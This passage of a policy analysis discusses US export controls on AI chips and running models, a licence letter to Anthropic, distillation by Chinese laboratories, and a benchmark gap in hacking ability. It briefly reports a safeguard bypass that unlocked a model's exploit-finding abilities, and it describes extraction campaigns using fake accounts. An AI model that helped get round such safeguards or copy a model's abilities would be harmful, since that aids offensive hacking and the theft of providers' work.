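A drawback of limiting chip rentals is that Washington may lose some influence over Chinese laboratories. The owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer, but if the laboratories switch to licensed H200s, smuggled B200s or Huawei's products in China, nobody outside the country will be able to turn those chips off. The laboratories may still have less computing power for some years.

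### Powers over weights and running models

The November rule also abolished the classification for weights. It tightened control on something useful in bulk while removing the government's only specific export control on an item that a recipient needs to obtain only once. The government gave up little in practice because it had never enforced that control.

The US government also kept the power to act case by case. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations remain in force. They allow the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, to notify a company by "is-informed" letter that a particular export needs a licence.

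The department sent one to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. It required the company to get a licence before providing its Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners in the United States. The reported reason was that someone had found a way around the safeguards, which let users use the models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic couldn't separate its foreign users from its American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

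The government soon relaxed the requirement, at least in part. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter, with tighter safeguards.

Legal commentators called this the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Unlike the rule on rented chips, the letter had no threshold, so a single question from a foreign customer needed a licence. Such a strict limit makes some sense if the danger is one person obtaining one working attack, but much less as a way to slow a rival laboratory, which needs a great many answers, and it burdened every user.

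Anthropic could withdraw access to a model that it ran on its own computers, but the government could not have used a letter to recall weights that someone had already downloaded or stolen.

There is no sign that the letter interrupted distillation. According to Anthropic, Alibaba and Moonshot ran their large campaigns from May to July, and nearly all the campaigns it described that year used models other than Mythos and Fable. A distiller that loses access to the best model can still learn from the next best, as Zhipu did when it gave up on Fable.

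Two pending bills in Congress would give these controls a firmer basis in law. The Remote Access Security Act would bring remote use of controlled technology under the export control statute, so BIS would no longer have to regulate it through chip shipments. H.R. 8283 targets model extraction, the use of a model's answers to copy its abilities. A law could make using fake accounts and resellers riskier, but a provider would still have to detect an extraction campaign before anyone could punish it.

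### Reported delays at Chinese laboratories

A week after the rule on rented chips took effect, Reuters reported the first signs of trouble at Chinese laboratories, citing anonymous people familiar with the companies. The Business Times published the story as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI (Zhipu) had planned to release its next leading model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One source attributed this partly to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the new limits on computing could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

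The chip rule can hardly have caused the existing delay, because it was only a week old and gave data centres that already served Chinese companies 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Distillation safeguards are a more plausible cause, especially as Anthropic had separately described Zhipu's failure to get what it wanted from Fable. But GLM-5.5 has about three trillion weights, four times as many as the existing model on which Z.AI built its latest release. An increase of that size could easily delay a project even without US government action.

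It is also unclear how much the delay matters. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, and the company says its new design makes it as good as models with two to three trillion weights. If that is right, Z.AI already has much of what it wanted from the larger model. The source could be using American restrictions as an excuse for an engineering problem, though few companies would choose to admit that their best model depends on a competitor's answers.

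Moonshot forecasts that the interval between its major releases will grow from about six months to 12 or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rent 36% of their AI computing power abroad. A laboratory that lost that share would need about nine and a half months to do six months' work. Moonshot's forecast therefore implies that it rents at least half of its computing power abroad or expects other difficulties too.

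If Moonshot released a model every 12 months, its newest model would be six months old on average, compared with three months now. Its average lag would therefore grow by three months even if each new model came as close to the leaders as the last. The formula for the delay caused by chip controls gives a similar order of magnitude. If Chinese developers lost 36% of their computing and replaced none of it, they would need about five months to make up for the loss through better methods, assuming that the computing needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months. With a halving time of 13 months, they would need about eight. Companies that find other chips would face a shorter delay.

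The market for rented chips reacted sooner than the laboratories could. The Business Times, citing a rental price index, reports that the hourly price of Nvidia's B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price drop fits a loss of Chinese demand, although new supply could also lower prices that much in a month. Rental prices inside China would be a better test, since they should rise if the rule is making computing power scarcer there.

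SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At the price Tencent agreed for 15,000 B200s in Japan, that sum would pay for about 157,000 B200s, or more than a third of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad. This comparison assumes that all the delayed or cancelled business was similar contracts with Chinese customers. Some of it may come back once data centres have their licences.

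### Measuring the gap before and after

Repeated tests of the models themselves would be better evidence than schedules and contracts. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
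| Full control of the target program, in 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed attacks on that network, in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

On the benchmark that contained the 41 tasks, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. The best Chinese model was improving but was still well behind the American models at the hardest part of the work. The testers had switched off those models' safeguards, so the results show the gap in ability but overstate the gap between the products customers can use. The overall estimate for K3 also has a wide margin of error because it is based on this benchmark alone.

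There is no simple way to convert these differences in performance into months. A laboratory could go from 0 to 20 of the 41 tasks quickly if it lacked only one necessary skill, or slowly if it lacked several.

CAISI's tests predate the November rule, so they are most useful as a baseline. Repeating them in the second half of 2027 could show whether the gap had widened, but it would still be hard to tell why. American providers strengthened their defences against distillation in the same months that the government restricted rented chips. Nvidia began selling licensed chips to China and then stopped. Huawei is making more chips, and progress at the leading American laboratories seems to have sped up, which would widen the gap even if nothing changed in China. In an earlier period, between September 2023 and January 2025, SCSP's figures show the gap between the best American and Chinese models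 shrinking sharply even as the United States tightened its chip controls.

Comparing laboratories could help separate the effects of the chip rule from those of the safeguards. If the companies that rented most of their chips abroad fall behind while those with their own data centres in China don't, the chip rule is the likely cause. If the delays fall mainly on the companies that relied most on Claude's answers, the safeguards are the more likely cause. But researchers would need to know how much each company rented and distilled, and companies have strong reasons to conceal both. Moonshot, for one, appears to have rented chips and distilled Claude on a large scale.

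### Costs and objections

Much of industry's complaint about the Diffusion Rule was about uncertainty. A company in a middle country could not be sure that any of the national quota would be left when it was ready to buy. CSIS expected firms to apply early, before finalising their orders, to reserve a place. It also asked how BIS would choose among applicants when the quota ran short, since the decision could determine which company dominated a national market. Operators who wanted the larger allowance might have had to disclose trade secrets to the American government.

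The 2026 rule has created a different kind of uncertainty, about whether earlier arrangements in which Chinese companies used foreign data centres were legal. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes contestable claims on this point. Operators who relied on statements by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2009 and 2014 may now have to defend contracts they thought were lawful. BIS also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the think tank CFR told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

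Allied governments objected to their place in the Diffusion Rule's ranking, which listed ten members of the European Union as close allies, including France and Germany, but left out others such as Poland and Portugal. The letter to Anthropic caused a second dispute because it came without published criteria and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

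Woodward and Rogoyski compare export controls on AI to American control of satellite navigation. The United States once degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Export controls could encourage friendly countries to build their own AI models or adopt Chinese open-weight ones, and either would weaken later American controls. The parallel is less close than Woodward and Rogoyski suggest, because a navigation system can serve for decades once built, while a country that wants its own leading model has to keep paying for larger training runs, which few can afford. Chinese models aren't a secure alternative either, since Beijing could stop its companies from publishing them.

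American export controls on strong encryption failed in the 1990s because researchers published the methods and programmers shared the software. That precedent applies well to open-weight models and published training methods. It is less relevant to closed weights, which their owners are trying to keep secret, and hardly relevant to chips.

Chinese critics had already accused Washington of extending its domestic policy abroad. That objection has more force against a rule that limits which customers a Malaysian company may serve from a data centre in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government may object too. Enforcement depends on such governments, because American officials can't inspect a foreign data centre without their cooperation.
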